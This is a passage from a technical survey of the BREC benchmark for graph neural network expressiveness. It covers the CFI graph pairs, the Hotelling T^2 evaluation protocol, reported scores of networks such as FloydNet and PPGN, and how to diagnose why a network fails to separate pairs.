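| Regular | 140 | 50 pairs of simple regular graphs, 50 strongly regular, 20 with the 4-vertex condition, 20 distance-regular | 50 |
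| Extension | 100 | Graphs that defeat particular extensions of message passing | 100 |
| CFI | 100 | CFI pairs over small base graphs | 60 |

Wang and Zhang found the Basic pairs by running 1-WL on all 11.7 million graphs with ten vertices. The test gave 83,074 of these graphs the same result as some other graph, and Wang and Zhang selected 60 pairs at random from among them. Methods such as counting small subgraphs or inspecting the neighbourhood of each vertex fail to distinguish the Extension pairs. The 4-vertex condition is a stricter form of strong regularity that also fixes the number of edges among the common neighbours of two vertices. Distance-regular graphs extend strong regularity to vertices further apart.

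The last column adds up to 270, so a network bounded by 3-WL cannot score above 67.5%. All vertices have the same input features, so a network can use only the structure of the graph.

### Which CFI pairs BREC contains

Wang and Zhang generated the CFI pairs over base graphs with three to seven vertices and selected 100 at random in three groups. They use the machine-learning numbering, so the treewidth rule translates the groups directly:

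| Pairs | Strongest test that fails | Weakest test that separates | Treewidth of the base graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1-WL (same as 2-WL) | 3-WL | 2 |
| 20 | 3-WL | 4-WL | 3 |
| 20 | 4-WL or higher | 5-WL or higher | 4 or more |

Wang and Zhang do not say which form of the construction they used, but the graph sizes they report suggest the original one. The largest CFI graph in BREC has 198 vertices. In the compact form, the largest possible base graph, $K_7$, gives 224 vertices, and the next largest, $K_7$ without one edge, gives 192, so no compact graph built from a seven-vertex base graph has 198.

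In the original form, the only base graph with at most seven vertices that gives this number is $K_6$ with a seventh vertex joined to two of its vertices. Its gadgets have $2 \cdot 44 + 4 \cdot 26 + 6 = 198$ vertices in total. Since this base graph has treewidth 5, 5-WL also fails to distinguish its pair, so the pairs in the last group of the table do not all have the same WL level.

The intermediate version, which merges outer vertices but keeps them, could also produce a graph with 198 vertices, but a second set of figures is evidence against it. Wang and Zhang recorded the exact structure within $k$ steps of every vertex and counted how many pairs this information separates. The count is 398 for $k = 8$, 399 for $k = 9$ and 400 for $k = 10$. In the original form, a base cycle of length 6 gives two 18-cycles in one graph and a 36-cycle in the other. Within eight steps of any vertex, both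 graphs look like a path of 17 vertices, and the 18-cycle closes only at nine steps. A base cycle of length 7 gives two 21-cycles and a 42-cycle, which first differ at ten steps. These would be the last two pairs to be separated. In the intermediate version, the pair over the 7-cycle would already differ at seven steps.

A network may need more layers on BREC's CFI pairs than on compact pairs over the same base graphs, because information travels more slowly between gadgets in the original form.

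### Training a network on one pair

The earlier test sets measure classification accuracy. For BREC this would require 800 classes, and the score would depend as much on how easily a network trains as on which graphs it can separate. The protocol instead trains a new network for each pair of graphs, solely to make the two outputs differ.

Let $f(G)$ be the network's output for a graph $G$, a vector with 16 entries. The loss is based on the cosine of the angle between the two outputs:

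$$\cos\big(f(G), f(H)\big) = \frac{f(G) \cdot f(H)}{\lVert f(G) \rVert \, \lVert f(H) \rVert}.$$

Training lowers the cosine between the two output vectors. If the architecture cannot separate the pair, both outputs are the same for any choice of weights, so training leaves the cosine at 1, apart from rounding. Wang and Zhang preferred the cosine to the distance between the outputs because a network can increase the distance by scaling up all its outputs, which also scales up the rounding errors.

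Training usually lasts at most about 20 epochs, and for most networks it stops earlier if the loss becomes small enough. Marey and Laclau (2026) ran the protocol on all 400 pairs for *Edge-Girth as a Structural Edge Feature for Graph Neural Networks* and stopped training at a loss of 0.2.

### Why a fixed cut-off misleads

Counting a pair as separated whenever the distance between the two outputs exceeds a fixed number, such as 0.0001, is unreliable because the size of the rounding error depends on the network, its weights and the size of the graph. Rounding depends on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, but $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Renumbering the vertices changes the order in which a network adds up its vectors, so the output changes slightly even though the graph is the same.

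If the cut-off is smaller than these errors, the test counts pairs as separated when the network cannot separate them. Wang and Zhang therefore consider cut-offs set by hand unreliable, especially for graphs that vary in size.

A larger cut-off would prevent some of these false separations but would also miss small real differences. No single cut-off suits all networks, because multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 multiplies every distance by 1,000 without changing which graphs the network can separate.

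### Comparing the difference with its fluctuation

The protocol measures how much the outputs fluctuate and asks whether the difference between the graphs is large in comparison. It creates $q = 32$ randomly renumbered copies of each graph, $G_1, \dots, G_{32}$ and $H_1, \dots, H_{32}$, and computes the differences

$$d_i = f(G_i) - f(H_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 32.$$

If the network cannot separate the pair, these vectors contain only rounding errors and should average out close to zero. Hotelling's $T^2$ statistic tests whether they do. With $\bar d$ for the mean of the differences and $S$ for their covariance matrix, it is

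$$T^2 = q\, \bar d^{\,\top} S^{-1} \bar d.$$

For outputs with a single entry, $T^2$ is 32 times the squared mean of the differences divided by their variance. If the differences have mean 0.00001 and standard deviation 0.000001, then $T^2 = 32 \cdot 10^2 = 3{,}200$. This is far above the one-dimensional threshold of about 4.2, so the pair counts as separated even though the mean is below a cut-off of 0.0001. If the mean is 0.001 and the standard deviation 0.01, the mean is above the cut-off, but $T^2 = 0.32$ and the difference is well within the fluctuation. Scaling all outputs by the same factor leaves $T^2$ unchanged.

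If the $d_i$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, $T^2$ follows a known distribution, a multiple of the $F$ distribution with $d$ and $q-d$ degrees of freedom, where $d$ is the number of entries in the output. Its 95th percentile gives the threshold:

$$\frac{(q-1)\,d}{q-d}\, F_{d,\,q-d}(0.95) = \frac{31 \cdot 16}{16}\, F_{16,16}(0.95) = 31 \cdot 2.33 \approx 72.34.$$

The value 72.34 holds only for 32 copies and 16 entries. A tester who changes either number has to recompute it, and $q$ must be larger than $d$, because otherwise $S$ has no inverse. In Python:

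```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import f

def t_squared(X, Y):
    # X, Y: one row per renumbered copy, one column per output entry
    D = np.asarray(X, dtype=float) - np.asarray(Y, dtype=float)
    mean = D.mean(axis=0)
    S = np.cov(D, rowvar=False)
    return len(D) * mean @ np.linalg.solve(S, mean)

def threshold(q=32, d=16, level=0.95):
    return (q - 1) * d / (q - d) * f.ppf(level, d, q - d)
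```

The calculation fails if an output entry does not fluctuate at all, because $S$ is then singular. This can happen with exact tests that return whole numbers, but one can compare their results directly.

A control guards against networks whose outputs depend on the numbering for other reasons, such as an arbitrary choice of eigenvectors. It applies the same calculation to two groups of copies of the same graph. The network separates a pair only if

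$$T^2_{\text{control}} < 72.34 < T^2_{\text{test}}.$$

Wang and Zhang accept a network's results only if the control succeeds for every pair and every random seed. Both groups of copies in the control come from the same graph, so the control cannot reveal a faulty CFI pair, such as one whose graphs differ in their number of vertices.

### The threshold is stricter in practice than its 5% suggests

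A threshold at the 95th percentile should produce a false separation in 5% of cases, so a network that cannot separate any pair in BREC would still be credited with about 20 of the 400. Marey and Laclau tested three ordinary message-passing networks (GCN, GIN and GatedGCN), which are bounded by 1-WL, and none of them separated any pairs. The controls also passed for all nine methods they tested. If the true rate were 5% and the pairs were independent, the probability that a method's 400 controls would all pass is about one in a billion. The statistic evidently does not follow its theoretical distribution on these networks. Here the deviation leads to fewer false separations, but another network could behave differently, so the threshold of 72.34 is better understood as a convention backed by the control than as a guarantee of a 5% error rate.

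Wang and Zhang also propose an adaptive version that sets a separate threshold for each pair. It computes $T^2$ for $p$ groups of copies of the first graph and $p$ groups of copies of the second, and uses the largest of these $2p$ values as the threshold. If the network cannot separate the pair, and the test value and these $2p$ values all come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the rate of false separations is $1/(2p+1)$. Wang and Zhang give the rate as $1/2^{2p}$, reasoning that the test value exceeds each of the others with probability 1/2, but these events are not independent because they all involve the same test value. For $p = 5$ the rate is 1 in 11, not 1 in 1,024. A rate below 5% requires $p$ to be at least 10, which means at least 20 groups of copies for every pair. Wang and Zhang use the fixed threshold for their reported results because it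 needs less computation.

### Choices that change the score

Wang and Zhang ran every network with ten random seeds and reported the best result, not the average. This suits their aim of finding out how much an architecture can separate, since one successful run shows that suitable weights exist, but it makes their results harder to compare with those in other papers. If single-run results are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Marey and Laclau used one seed, so their scores should tend to be lower for the same network. Wang and Zhang also tuned settings such as the number of layers on the same 400 pairs that determine the score, which is another reason to read their results as upper estimates.

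In principle, random weights are enough to show that an architecture can separate a pair, but the difference they produce may be too small to distinguish from rounding errors. Wang and Zhang compared trained and random weights, and they attribute the benefit of training to the way it magnifies real differences while leaving rounding errors mostly unchanged.

In one experiment in *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts*, Talhi, Wolf and Monod (2026) used random weights and counted a pair as separated if the average cosine between the outputs was below 0.95. With their new readout on a GIN network, three pairs counted as failures because their average cosine was 0.973, even though rounding error alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that large from 1. A strict cut-off on untrained outputs can therefore miss real separations, while a lenient one can lead to false ones.

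The number of layers matters most for CFI pairs. Exact 3-WL separates only 209 pairs after two rounds and needs five to reach its total of 270. PPGN, a network that stores a vector for every pair of vertices, has the same theoretical power as 3-WL. Marey and Laclau ran it with two layers to save memory, and it separated none of the 100 CFI pairs, compared with 23 for Wang and Zhang's five-layer version. In *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), one layer was enough for most of the pairs in BREC on which only 1-WL fails, while accuracy on the CFI pairs varied between 3% and 6% with the number of layers and the distance measure. The number of samples has a similar effect in networks that rely on random samples of the graph. In Wang and Zhang's tests, DropGNN, which deletes random vertices, separated 177 pairs with 100 samples and 260 with 1,200, but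 ran out of memory with 1,600.

Some papers report BREC scores under a different rule. *Message-passing graph persistence* (Franco, Moura and colleagues, 2026) computes descriptors of each graph with random weights in double precision, which keeps about 16 digits instead of 7. It counts two graphs as different if any entry differs by more than $10^{-6}$, and requires the descriptor to stay the same under three renumberings. This rule is reasonable for a fixed descriptor because errors in double precision are usually far smaller than $10^{-6}$. But it involves no training and no selection among ten seeds, so its scores may differ from Wang and Zhang's because of the procedure alone.

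A simplified protocol can give a much higher figure than the official one. Talhi and colleagues use a simplified version, "RPC-lite", in which a classifier learns to tell renumbered copies of the two graphs apart and then has to classify new copies. Their readout reaches an average accuracy of 0.901. Guessing already gives 0.5, so this is not the share of pairs separated. A network that classified 80% of the pairs perfectly and guessed on the rest would score about the same. When they applied the official protocol to 260 of the pairs, the same readout with the same type of network separated 56, or 22%.

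Two BREC scores are comparable only if each comes with the decision rule, the number of seeds and layers, the numerical precision and the list of pairs the network actually processed.

### Running cost and omitted pairs

Training 400 networks sounds expensive, but each one sees only copies of two small graphs. Marey and Laclau ran nine methods on all 400 pairs in 6.5 hours, using only the processor of an Apple M3 Pro with 18 GB of memory. For networks that examine many subgraphs or large sets of vertices, the cost is far higher. Wang and Zhang measured the following times with an RTX 4090 graphics card:

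| Network | What it processes | Preparation | Evaluation | Pairs run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN | All pairs of vertices | 47 seconds | 156 seconds | 400 |
| I²-GNN | Subgraphs with marked vertices | 2.9 hours | 1.9 hours | 340 |
| KP-GNN | Neighbourhoods of up to 8 steps | 20 hours | 15 minutes | 400 |
| KC-SetGNN | Sets of up to three vertices | 33 hours | 1.6 hours | 270 |
| OSAN | Samples with deleted edges | Under 1 second | 52 hours | 400 |

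The evaluation time is for one combination of settings, so a search over learning rates and layer numbers multiplies it.

Wang and Zhang did not run five of the 16 networks on every pair (see the last column), because some pairs took too much time or memory. I²-GNN and GSN, a network that counts small subgraphs, did not run on the 20 pairs with the 4-vertex condition or the 40 CFI pairs that 3-WL cannot separate. KC-SetGNN, Graphormer and SSWL_P, a subgraph network, ran only on the 270 pairs that 3-WL separates. The published scores count the omitted pairs as failures.

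Wang and Zhang justify leaving 40 of the 100 CFI pairs untested by saying that the networks in question are weaker than 3-WL, so their scores are not too high. The omission does not change the score of a network bounded by 3-WL. But I²-GNN is not bounded by 3-WL, because it separates all 50 strongly regular pairs, on which 3-WL fails. Its result of 21 out of 100 CFI pairs is therefore 21 out of the 60 tested.

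An evaluation can also omit all the CFI pairs. Talhi and colleagues ran the official protocol only on the first 260 pairs in BREC's order, which are the Basic, simple regular, strongly regular and Extension pairs. The CFI pairs come next, so the result of 56 out of 260 does not cover them.

They say they stopped there because the protocol trains a separate network for each pair and because their readout has to compute the symmetries of every graph, which is slow for highly symmetric graphs. On the 193 pairs they timed, one pass of the readout over a pair took a median of 0.02 seconds, but at least 834 seconds for the slowest 1% of pairs. With 32 renumberings and 50 epochs, the protocol repeats this step 1,600 times. They estimate that the readout then takes about half a minute in total for the median pair and 371 hours (more than 15 days) for a pair at the 99th percentile. Storing the symmetries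 once per graph and translating them to each renumbered copy would avoid much of the repetition, and Talhi and colleagues did this in their simplified protocol.

CFI graphs are difficult for any such method because they have many symmetries. The 198-vertex graphs in BREC have at least $2^{17-7+1} = 2{,}048$ symmetries if they come from the base graph identified above.

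## Scores so far and why networks fall short

In 2024, the best neural network separated 38 of BREC's 100 CFI pairs, while exact 3-WL, which many such networks imitate, separates 60. Two years later, one network matched exact 3-WL, and a larger version separated 99. The low scores have several causes, so a tester has to find out which one applies before trying a remedy.

### The scores of 2024

Wang and Zhang (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness*, the conference version of their BREC study, report results for 16 networks and several exact procedures. A selection:

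| Method | How it works | CFI pairs (of 100) | All pairs (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 3-WL | Colours triples of vertices | 60 | 270 |
| SSWL_P | Marks one vertex per copy of the graph and passes messages within and between copies | 38 | 248 |
| PPGN | Stores a vector for every pair of vertices | 23 | 233 |
| I²-GNN | Works on subgraphs with marked vertices | 21 | 281 |
| Graphormer | Transformer that uses shortest-path distances | 10 | 79 |
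| δ-k-LGNN | Stores a vector for every pair, but updates it only from neighbours | 6 | 216 |
| KC-SetGNN | Stores a vector for sets of up to three vertices | 1 | 211 |
| GSN | Adds counts of small subgraphs to message passing | 0 | 254 |

A network's total score is a poor guide to its CFI score. I²-GNN has the highest total of the 16 networks but separates fewer CFI pairs than PPGN. GSN separates 21 more pairs than PPGN overall but no CFI pairs.

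GSN scores zero because it counts only connected subgraphs with up to four vertices. In the original construction, such a subgraph reaches across at most one base edge. Since the twist can move to a different base edge, the counts are the same in both graphs.

### FloydNet

Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), in *FloydNet*, describe a network that matches exact 3-WL on every BREC pair. It stores a vector $R_{ik}$ for each ordered pair of vertices and updates it by way of every third vertex $j$, called a pivot. The name comes from the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds shortest routes from $i$ to $k$ by joining a route from $i$ to $j$ to one from $j$ to $k$. FloydNet combines the two vectors in a similar way, but it learns how to combine them and how much weight to give each pivot:

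$$\kappa_{ijk} = A R_{ij} + B R_{jk}, \qquad \nu_{ijk} = C R_{ij} + D R_{jk},$$

$$\alpha_{ijk} = \frac{\exp\big(\langle Q R_{ik}, \kappa_{ijk}\rangle/\sqrt{d}\,\big)}{\sum_{p} \exp\big(\langle Q R_{ik}, \kappa_{ipk}\rangle/\sqrt{d}\,\big)}, \qquad o_{ik} = \sum_j \alpha_{ijk}\, \nu_{ijk}.$$

Here $A$, $B$, $C$, $D$ and $Q$ are learned matrices and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The layer applies another linear map to $o_{ik}$ and adds the result to the old $R_{ik}$. The larger versions, 3-FloydNet and 4-FloydNet, store vectors for triples and quadruples and put the same pivot into each position in turn, as $k$-FWL does.

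| Version | Exact test it imitates | CFI pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloydNet | 2-FWL (3-WL) | 60 | 270 |
| 3-FloydNet | 3-FWL (4-WL) | 80 | 380 |
| 4-FloydNet | 4-FWL (5-WL) | 99 | 399 |

Each version of FloydNet separates exactly the same pairs as the $k$-FWL test it imitates. Yu and colleagues prove that $k$-FloydNet can only separate pairs that $k$-FWL separates, so when both separate the same number of pairs, they must be the same pairs. Comparing the pairs is still a useful check for rounding errors, which could have made FloydNet separate pairs that $k$-FWL does not.

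The theorem gives only an upper bound, and in general the network is weaker than the test. Its weights $\alpha$ add up to 1, so it computes an average, and an average does not change when every item in a collection appears twice as often. A colouring test would distinguish the two collections. This weakness cannot matter on BREC, because the two graphs in a pair have the same number of vertices and every update averages over all the vertices of its graph, so one collection of pivots can never be a doubled version of the other.

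For BREC, the network has 32 layers but vectors of only two numbers. It uses a single attention head and double precision, and it omits the small feed-forward network that normally follows attention. The narrow vectors save a lot of memory at the higher orders. On BREC's largest graphs, which have 198 vertices, one layer has to handle:

| Version | Tuples | Memory for their vectors | Combinations of a tuple and a pivot |
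|---|---|---|---|
| FloydNet | 39,204 | 0.6 MB | 7.8 million |
| 3-FloydNet | 7.8 million | 124 MB | 1.5 billion |
| 4-FloydNet | 1.5 billion | 25 GB | 304 billion |

Ordinary backpropagation stores the vectors of every layer, and for 4-FloydNet these would take up about 790 GB per graph unless the program recomputed them. Yu and colleagues wrote an optimised routine for pairs that avoids storing all the combinations. At 256 vertices, the unoptimised version took 61.5 times as long and used 31.6 times as much memory. The higher-order versions have only a proof-of-concept implementation.

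FloydNet separates 60 CFI pairs and PPGN only 23, although both are modeled on 2-FWL. FloydNet has 32 layers to PPGN's five, uses double precision, and combines node pairs by attention instead of matrix multiplication. No experiment varies these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

Adding precomputed features from KP-GNN, a network that examines neighbourhoods of several steps, raises FloydNet's total from 270 to 326. All 56 additional pairs are regular graphs, and the CFI score stays at 60, so local features evidently do not replace a higher order on the CFI pairs.

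### The one remaining pair

4-FloydNet and exact 4-FWL fail to separate only one BREC pair. Since 4-FWL fails, the treewidth rule implies that the pair's base graph has treewidth at least 5. BREC's base graphs have at most seven vertices, and the only such graph with treewidth above 5 is $K_7$, whose CFI graphs would be larger than any graph in BREC. The treewidth is therefore exactly 5, and 5-FWL should separate the pair. This is an inference from the treewidth rule, and Yu and colleagues draw no conclusion about higher tests from this pair.

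It is probably the pair with 198 vertices, whose likely base graph, identified in the previous section, has treewidth 5. If so, the base graphs of the other 19 pairs in BREC's hardest CFI group have treewidth 4.

A 5-FloydNet would need about 4.9 terabytes to store one layer's vectors on a graph of this size. A smaller pair, such as the 96-vertex compact pair over $K_6$, would be better for testing networks at that level.

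### Resistance features and a quantum network

In *CLEARMIND*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) add electrical features to a GIN. They treat each edge as a resistor and compute the effective resistance between every two vertices. From the resulting matrix, they take the 16 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and give each vertex the absolute values of its entries in those eigenvectors. Their network, AG-GIN, separates 33 CFI pairs and 280 pairs in total when the best of ten seeds is used for each pair. Without the features, a GIN separates none. The eigenvalues alone, with no training, separate 7 CFI pairs.

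Zhang and colleagues correctly report 33 as the highest CFI accuracy among the trained models they compare, but they leave out SSWL_P, which had already reached 38 in 2024, and FloydNet, which scored 60.

The score also needs care because the 33 CFI pairs need not all be among the 60 that 3-WL separates. 3-WL is an upper bound on what 2-FWL can compute from resistances, yet AG-GIN separates 87 pairs of regular graphs and exact 3-WL only 50. Zhang and colleagues explain that AG-GIN uses individual eigenvectors, which the matrix does not determine when an eigenvalue is repeated. Taking absolute values removes only the ambiguity of sign.

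AG-GIN passes BREC's control for renumbered copies, but the control tests the choice of eigenvectors only if the program computes them afresh for each copy. If the program computes them once and renumbers them along with the vertices, all copies share the same arbitrary choice, and AG-GIN would pass even if its output depended on that choice. According to the paper, the features are computed once per graph, which could mean either procedure. Anyone reproducing the result should recompute the eigenvectors for each copy.

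*Scalable Message-Passing Quantum Graph Neural Networks in the Weisfeiler-Leman Hierarchy* (Raj, Coyle and colleagues, 2026) tests a quantum network, simulated on ordinary computers, on a single CFI pair. The pair uses the original CFI construction over a triangle, so one graph is two 9-cycles and the other is an 18-cycle. The network stores a vector for every set of $j$ vertices. With $j = 3$ it classified renumbered copies of the two graphs perfectly in all five runs, and with $j = 1$ or 2 it was no better than guessing. This matches the theory, but the test used the easiest CFI pair.

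Raj and colleagues also ran an exact version of their test, and no other, on the 219 BREC pairs with at most 25 vertices. Only one of these is a CFI pair, because the outer vertices of the original form put almost all the other CFI pairs over that limit. Their study therefore adds no network score on BREC's CFI pairs.

### Separating limits of design from limits of training

A network may score low because its architecture cannot separate the pairs, or because training fails to produce a network that does. To distinguish these causes, Wang and Zhang built an exact version of each network by replacing its learned layers with injective hash functions. The exact version of PPGN is equivalent to 3-WL and separates 270 pairs, while the trained network separates 233.

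The difference of 37 lies entirely in the CFI category, because PPGN separates all 210 non-CFI pairs that 3-WL can separate. The difference from 3-WL also lies entirely in this category for other networks that are bounded by 3-WL and separate these 210 pairs. In the table, DE+NGNN runs message passing on the neighbourhood of each vertex and labels the vertices with distances, and SUN is another subgraph network.

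| Network | CFI pairs, exact version | CFI pairs, trained | All pairs, random weights | All pairs, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN | 60 | 23 | 212 | 233 |
| δ-k-LGNN | 57 | 6 | 58 | 216 |
| SSWL_P | 52 | 38 | 224 | 248 |
| DE+NGNN | 37 | 21 | 226 | 231 |
| SUN | 22 | 13 | 216 | 223 |
| KC-SetGNN | 3 | 1 | 207 | 211 |

One of Wang and Zhang's tables gives a trained total of 258 for SSWL_P, but the four categories add up to 248, the figure used here.

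KC-SetGNN and δ-k-LGNN have similarly low CFI scores for different reasons. The tested version of KC-SetGNN leaves out sets of three vertices with no edges between them, which are most of the sets in a large, sparse CFI graph. Even the exact version separates only three CFI pairs, so more training could gain at most two. δ-k-LGNN could separate 57 pairs but separates only 6, so almost all of its shortfall comes from how it was set up or trained.

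### Neighbourhoods that are too small

Many subgraph networks process only the vertices within a fixed number of steps (the radius) of a centre. Wang and Zhang's counts for exact neighbourhoods, which the previous section used for radii 8 to 10, give the maximum number of pairs such a network could separate. The maximum is 252 pairs at radius 1, none of them CFI pairs, and 300 at radius 3, which is every pair outside the CFI category.

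| Radius | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs separated | 300 | 327 | 326 | 385 | 398 | 398 | 399 | 400 |

The cycles of the base graph explain these jumps, as they did for the last two pairs in the previous section. Base triangles require radius 4, base cycles of length 4 require radius 6, and those of length 5 require radius 7. The number of separated pairs rises sharply at these three radii.

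The small drop from 327 to 326 looks odd because a larger neighbourhood contains the smaller one. Wang and Zhang explain that they encode only the neighbourhood of the chosen radius, not the smaller ones.

Trained networks don't always improve with a larger radius either. Several did best with radius 6. NGNN, which is DE+NGNN without the distance labels, did best with radius 1, while DE+NGNN could use radius 8. Wang and Zhang say this is because a simple inner network cannot extract useful information from a large subgraph unless labels mark each vertex's distance from the centre.

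Choosing the radius by the total score can reduce the CFI score to zero. With radius 1, NGNN separates 166 pairs, nearly all the pairs its exact version can separate, but no network limited to radius 1 separates any CFI pair in BREC. Testers interested in CFI pairs should tune the radius on ones built from base graphs that BREC doesn't use.

### Too few layers

Each layer of a network imitates at most one round of refinement, so a network with fewer layers than the test needs rounds will fail even with perfect weights. Exact 3-WL progresses on BREC as follows:

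| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs separated | 193 | 209 | 217 | 264 | 270 |

Of the 270 pairs, 210 are outside the CFI category, so at most 53 of the 60 CFI pairs remain unseparated after three rounds, and at most six after four. Almost all the pairs added as the number separated rises from 217 to 264 are CFI pairs, so removing one or two layers from a network can eliminate most of its CFI score while hardly affecting its score on the other pairs. This is consistent with the two-layer PPGN of Marey and Laclau, which separated no CFI pairs.

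Five rounds of 2-FWL are enough for graphs with long cycles because each round joins two shorter connections at a common vertex, roughly doubling the distance covered. In δ-k-LGNN, information moves only one edge per layer. Wang and Zhang gave it six layers and attribute its low CFI score to this limited reach.

Depth cannot explain PPGN's result in the same way. By Grohe's conversion between the two numberings, 2-FWL needs at most one round more than 3-WL, so five rounds of 2-FWL separate at least 264 pairs. PPGN had five layers, so a lack of layers can account for at most six of its 37 missing pairs. At least 31 must have another cause.

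### How many rounds a harder pair can take

BREC's graphs are small. On larger CFI pairs, the number of rounds can grow much faster than it does on cycles.

A base grid with two rows and $l$ columns has treewidth 2, so 2-FWL separates the pair, and three cops catch the robber. Two cops can block a column and confine the robber to one side. The third cop can move the blockade forward by a vertex, but it cannot jump to the middle of the robber's territory, because a single cop does not block a column. The cops therefore have to sweep the grid step by step, which takes a number of rounds proportional to $l$. On a base cycle, by contrast, two cops hold the ends of the robber's territory and the third can land halfway between them, so the territory halves with each move.

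In 2001 Fürer proved that for every $h$ there are pairs of graphs with about $n$ vertices that $h$-FWL separates only after a number of rounds proportional to $n$. $(3h-1)$-FWL separates the same pairs in about $\log n$ rounds, because the additional pebbles allow a binary search. A network can therefore use a higher order instead of more layers, but each layer then takes much more computation.

*Compressing CFI Graphs and Lower Bounds for the Weisfeiler-Leman Refinements* showed that a test of fixed dimension can need more than a linear number of rounds, a question that had been open for two decades. Its construction starts from a very long base graph and merges gadgets that lie far apart, which sharply reduces the number of vertices but keeps the chase between cops and robber long. For every $k \geq 2$, some of these graphs with $n$ vertices require on the order of $n^{k/2}$ rounds of $k$-FWL.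 That is linear for 2-FWL, $n^{1.5}$ for 3-FWL and $n^2$ for 4-FWL.

These are worst cases, and a typical benchmark pair needs far fewer rounds, but they show that no fixed number of layers is enough for all graph sizes. Before testing a network, the builder should run the exact test on the pair and record the round in which it succeeds. For a network limited to local messages, the builder should count the rounds separately, using the exact version of that network's update.

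### Training that does not find suitable weights

Some networks' scores depend heavily on training. δ-k-LGNN separates 58 pairs with random weights and 216 after training, while PPGN goes from 212 to 233. GSN separates 254 either way because its information comes from the precomputed counts. The two networks that improved in about 20 epochs might improve further with longer training or a different starting point, so their scores don't depend on architecture alone.

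An experiment by Raj and colleagues illustrates how training can fail to start. They tested PPGN on a pair of graphs, one made of two 9-cycles and the other a single 18-cycle, which 2-FWL separates in its third round. The networks they trained had only one or two layers, too few to separate the pair, and stayed at chance. They also tested 81 untrained networks with 1, 4 or 16 layers, several widths and three activation functions. In every case the outputs for the two graphs agreed to within $10^{-15}$, about the size of rounding errors in double precision, which leaves gradient descent no difference to amplify.

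This is better described as a property of random weights, because a four-layer network with suitable weights can tell the two graphs apart. Raj and colleagues call it a property of the architecture on this pair. Let $M$ be the adjacency matrix. PPGN can multiply matrices, so four layers can compute $M^2$, $M^4$, $M^8$ and $M^9$. The diagonal of $M^9$ counts closed walks of length 9. In a 9-cycle there are two from every vertex, one in each direction, and in an 18-cycle there are none. The diagonal sums to 36 for the pair of 9-cycles and 0 for the 18-cycle. Networks with random weights do not come close to performing this computation.

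Numerical precision matters for the same reason. Rounding errors are several hundred million times smaller in double precision than in single precision, so a real but tiny difference lost in single precision can still be detectable in double precision. The higher precision may have helped FloydNet.

### Finding the cause of a failure

The first step is to run the exact version of the network on the same pair, with the same radius and number of layers. If the exact version fails, training cannot help, but if it succeeds, the cause is in the weights or the arithmetic. The table below starts from what a tester is likely to observe.

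| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The network separates most other pairs but no CFI pairs | The radius is too small, or the network counts only small patterns | Find the smallest radius at which the exact neighbourhoods differ, and test again with that radius |
| It separates pairs over short base cycles but not over long ones | Too few layers | Count the rounds that the exact version needs, and use at least that many layers |
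| The exact version fails even with unlimited radius and rounds | The architecture cannot separate the pair | Confirm this with the rule for the base graph, and stop tuning |
| The exact version succeeds, but the untrained outputs are equal up to rounding | Training has no difference to amplify | Set the weights by hand if possible, or train first on a pair with shorter cycles |
| Results vary strongly between seeds | Optimisation | Try more seeds, epochs and learning rates, and report the results for each seed |
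| The pair counts as separated in double precision only | The difference is smaller than single-precision rounding errors | Keep double precision, and train for longer to enlarge the difference |
| The score falls when the radius or the number of layers increases | The network has become harder to train | Add distance labels, and compare the outputs before and after training |
| The score exceeds a proven upper bound | Rounding errors, features that depend on vertex order, or a faulty pair | Compare renumbered copies of one graph, and recompute all features for each copy |

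The last symptom can look like a success. When Wang and Zhang replaced their statistical test with a fixed cut-off of 0.0001, PPGN appeared to separate 392 pairs, 122 more than the 3-WL limit. With the same cut-off, it also wrongly separated renumbered copies of the same graph in 189 cases.

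## What a pass or a failure supports

A test on a CFI pair shows whether one model separates two graphs, but claims about expressiveness cover all graphs. *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning* (2025) writes $f_2 \preceq f_1$ if $f_2$ also fails on every pair of graphs that $f_1$ fails to separate. A model $f$ is bounded by 4-WL if $f \preceq$ 4-WL, and it is at least as strong as 4-WL if 4-WL $\preceq f$. A single pair can refute either claim, but no finite set of pairs can prove one.

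| Result | What follows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A network reliably separates a pair that defeats 4-WL | The architecture is not bounded by 4-WL | Whether it separates everything that 4-WL separates |
| A trained network fails on a pair that 4-WL separates | These weights do not separate the pair | Whether other weights or more layers would |
| The exact version of the network, run until its colours are stable, fails on such a pair | The architecture is not as strong as 4-WL | Whether it separates some pair that defeats 4-WL |
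| A model and 4-WL separate the same pairs in a benchmark | They agree on those pairs | How they compare on all other graphs |

The first two rows differ because an architecture can separate a pair if at least one choice of weights does. One success, even with random weights, is enough to show this, but a failure shows the opposite only if it holds for every choice of weights. "Reliably" means that the difference between the two graphs exceeds the differences between renumbered copies of the same graph. If a theorem bounds the model by 4-WL, a pass on a pair that 4-WL cannot separate points to an error in the test or in the code.

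A model that gives the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph the same output cannot count 4-cliques, because the two graphs contain different numbers of them. A model that separates the graphs may have used some other difference, so a pass does not prove that it can count 4-cliques.

### Line-graph WL

A test that Yang published in 2026, which runs the Weisfeiler-Leman tests on the line graph $L(G)$ instead of $G$, shows that a benchmark score can be misleading. The line graph has one vertex for each edge of $G$, and two of its vertices are adjacent when those edges share an end. Whitney proved that the line graph of a connected graph determines the graph, except that the triangle and the star with three leaves both have a triangle as their line graph. Using $L(G)$ therefore loses almost no information in principle, but it changes what a test of fixed level can detect. On connected graphs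 other than the two exceptions, 1-WL becomes strictly weaker and 3-WL strictly stronger.

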